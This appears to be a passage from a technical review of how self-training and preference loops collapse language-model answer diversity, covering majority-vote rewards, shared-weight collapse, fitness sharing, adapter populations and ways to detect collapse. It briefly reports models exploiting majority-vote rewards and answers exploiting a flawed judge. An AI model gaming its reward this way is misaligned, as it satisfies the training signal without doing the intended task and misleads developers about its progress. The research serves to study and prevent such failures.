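Without the bonus, one answer took over on 66% to 79% of the problems that were still open at the start. A bonus of 0.6 cut this to at most 2%. The same bonus failed when it was added after GRPO had divided the rewards by their spread, because that division inflates the reward for agreement when the answers have nearly collapsed into one. A bonus added at that point had to be two to four times as strong.

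| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept far more correct answers available but lost nearly all the gain in pass@1. The last row suggests that a user with a good way of choosing among 32 answers would have done best with the untrained model. However, the choice of problems put majority voting at a disadvantage, and the runs lasted only 200 steps.

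### How collapse spreads between problems

An analysis of one problem at a time can't explain why a model would give the same answer to unrelated problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to shared weights. In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is common to all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. A general preference for short answers, or for the number 0, would be part of $v$. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives signal from every problem.

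Two processes then race. Each problem moves towards its own majority answer, more slowly the more problems there are. Meanwhile any chance imbalance in $v$ grows as long as the problems remain undecided. With three samples per problem, "undecided" means that the likelier answer has a probability below 79%. The imbalance wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\,[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

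Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $F(a)$ is how fast a problem with starting confidence $a$ moves towards its majority answer, and $F^\star$ is the maximum of this speed over all problems. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a 62% probability for each problem's preferred answer, the critical number was 536. Doubling $\lambda$ cut the critical number to about a fifth. When every problem started outside the undecided range, no run collapsed.

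This fits what happens in language models. According to Ding, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that majority-vote training was stable on up to 128 problems, but that the model consistently exploited its reward when trained on 512 or more. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 problems, the model settled on one answer to each and kept its accuracy. Their success with easy problems also fits, because the model is more confident on those from the start.

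Ding tested the cause directly in a small Transformer that had to determine whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to cancel any push common to all inputs never collapsed, but adding a shared term back caused collapse to return. Forecasts from the initial network ranked the runs well by risk of collapse, but correctly predicted whether a run would collapse in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

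A bonus for variety in the pooled answers stopped the Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers instead followed another shared pattern, which kept the two answers balanced but had nothing to do with the task. Answers can therefore vary across prompts without depending on the question in the right way.

Because prompts share weights, training on some can also correct mistakes on others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 2026) compared the updates from majority votes with those from correct answers in five models. Averaged over many prompts, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction. A prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers, and the errors of wrong majorities cancel out because they differ from prompt to prompt. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 began with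 a wrong majority. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

Labeling errors cancel out only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of correct labels at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on length, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In a preference loop, a judge that favors long or confident answers makes the same mistake on every prompt, so its errors don't cancel out. With a standard reward model, however, the cosine was 0.98, so a typical judge's bias may be small at first and cause harm as it accumulates.

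The repair and the collapse can both be real because they concern different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 steps, and even in that time errors accumulated slightly faster than they would by chance. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels.

### Models that train on selected output

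Preference loops are one case of training models on text or images that earlier models produced and people selected. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single model retrained on the outputs people pick can converge to the distribution with the highest expected reward. Average quality improves, but outputs with lower rewards disappear, including answers that only a minority likes.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models that also train on each other's output. Both models settle at a stable point if each round includes enough real data, though the proof assumes a smooth and strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. In this setting, selecting more data can make a model worse by its own standard, because the selected data change the first model, which changes the second, and the first then trains on the second's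 output.

In the illustration, selection pushes a model by (1, −1), and only the first coordinate counts as quality. After the feedback, the stable point moves by (−0.5, −2.5), so quality falls. The example shows that the reversal is mathematically possible, but its feedback is so strong that repeated retraining would move the model away from the stable point.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment with two image generators. One model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Giving the first model 2,000 more selected images raised its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it when the share was larger. The experiment measured reward and not variety, so it shows where such loops lead but not how much variety they lose.

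Repeatedly training a model on its own output doesn't always amplify its habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model a trait such as misanthropy, then ran repeated DPO on its own answers. The trait didn't grow when every cycle restarted from the original model. Most preference loops instead continue from the previous cycle's model, so small changes can build up.

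### Sharing the credit for a win

Coevolution researchers met the same narrowing early, because copies of one successful individual can fill a population. Rosin and Belew, who proposed the hall of fame, also proposed *competitive fitness sharing*. Each test is worth one point, which all the candidates that pass it divide among themselves:

$$f(s) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{G(s,t)}{\sum_{s' \in S} G(s',t)}$$

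Suppose candidates A, B and C each pass tests 1 and 2, and D passes only test 3. If each pass earns one point, A, B and C score 2 and D scores 1, so D will probably die out, leaving no candidate that can pass test 3. With sharing, the candidates that pass a test split its point equally, so A, B and C each score about 0.67 and D scores 1.

A bonus for rare answers rewards any unusual answer, right or wrong, whereas fitness sharing rewards only unusual successes. With reliable tests, fitness sharing can therefore promote a correct minority answer, which symmetric exploration can't do. It is risky when the judge is unreliable, because an answer that exploits a flaw no other answer exploits receives the whole point.

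### Several models at once

Another remedy is to keep several populations apart, so that they don't all settle on the same solution. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) made this practical for language models by training many *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, on one frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Four teacher adapters wrote programming problems, and four student adapters tried to solve them. The system checked the answers by running the code. A teacher's reward was the share of its student's attempts that failed, or zero if all failed. Every ten steps, altered or recombined copies of the best adapters replaced the worst quarter of the teachers and the worst quarter of the students.

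For comparison, a single adapter wrote and solved its own problems, as in *Absolute Zero*. It soon solved almost all of them because they kept getting simpler. By step 100, some involved only a function that multiplies a number by 3. The population's problems instead grew longer and more complex. The researchers also divided the space of possible program structures into 4,096 cells. The population kept filling new cells throughout the 200 steps, while the single adapter stopped early.

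| Average score | Three programming tests | LiveCodeBench alone | Seven mathematics tests | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.9% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| Single adapter | 54.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student | 57.1% | 17.3% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Four teachers, four students | 58.9% | 27.4% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Eight of each, half the training | 56.8% | 20.9% | 36.4% | 42.5% |

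The last three rows give the students' scores. One teacher and one student achieved almost all of the overall gain, so separating the two roles seems to matter more than having a population. The larger group's clear advantage was on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems. The single adapter's average varied by about three points between runs, as much as the gain. The paper's main text and appendix also give slightly different baseline scores.

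The experiment measured how varied the problems were but did not measure the variety of the students' solutions. The students ended up fairly similar in ability, and using the best adapter for each test raised the overall average only to 47.1%.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* makes variety part of the goal. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. A new solution competes only with the solution already in its cell, so a mediocre but unusual solution survives until a better one of the same kind appears. *Digital Red Queen* used MAP-Elites within each round.

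When solutions compete with one another, "best" and "different" are hard to define because both depend on the opponent. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) therefore have all the stored solutions play the same opponents before choosing which ones the other side should face next. One of their methods groups solutions by which opponents they do well or badly against, and takes the best of each group. In three simulated games, choosing by tournament produced stronger and more varied solutions than the original method, which chose by behaviour alone.

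To preserve diversity, a preference loop could sort the answers to each prompt into kinds and pair the best and worst answers within each kind. If brief answers were one kind, they would compete only with each other, and training would be less likely to eliminate them. The kinds have to be based on meaning or method, because sorting by wording would preserve only surface variety, which tends to survive anyway.

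### What variety costs

Preference losses themselves reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO greatly over-represent the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms and the reference model uses them equally often. The 60:40 split gives odds of 1.5, which the optimal policy under either method raises to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the policy uses the favoured word 98% of the time.

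The paper proposes a loss that weights variety separately from closeness to the reference model, and reports more varied text and problem-solving attempts. This variety can leave fewer people satisfied, depending on how preferences divide. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a policy that always gives it satisfies 60% of them, while a policy that matches the split satisfies $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. The gap is largest, at 12.5 points, when preferences divide 75 to 25. Hardly anyone would mind if the choice were between synonyms. But on a question of fact, a 75–25 split probably means that a quarter of the people are wrong, and reproducing it would only add errors.

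Whether the bonus is worthwhile also depends on how the answers are used. In Hwang and Hwang's test, it lowered pass@1 by 11.6 points and raised pass@32 by 14.9 points. This is a bad trade for a chatbot that shows one answer, but possibly a good one for a loop whose next round can reliably pick the best sample.

### When to expect collapse, and how to see it

Collapse is most likely when an answer's reward rises with how often the policy produces it, as happens with majority votes, log-probability rewards and judges that favour familiar text. The risk grows when the policy initially has no clearly preferred answer to many prompts, when the training set is large, and when training doesn't keep the policy close to a fixed reference model.

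To detect loss of diversity, a developer can set aside 500 problems with known answers and sample 32 answers to each after every round. If pass@1 rises and pass@32 holds steady, the policy is usefully concentrating on correct answers. A drop in pass@32 of more than about six points is unlikely to be chance and means that correct answers are disappearing. The developer should also pool the final answers to all 500 problems. If one answer is much more common in the pool than in the answer key, collapse is spreading between problems, and training should stop before accuracy falls. For open-ended prompts, the developer can sort the answers by approach and track the effective number of approaches per prompt.
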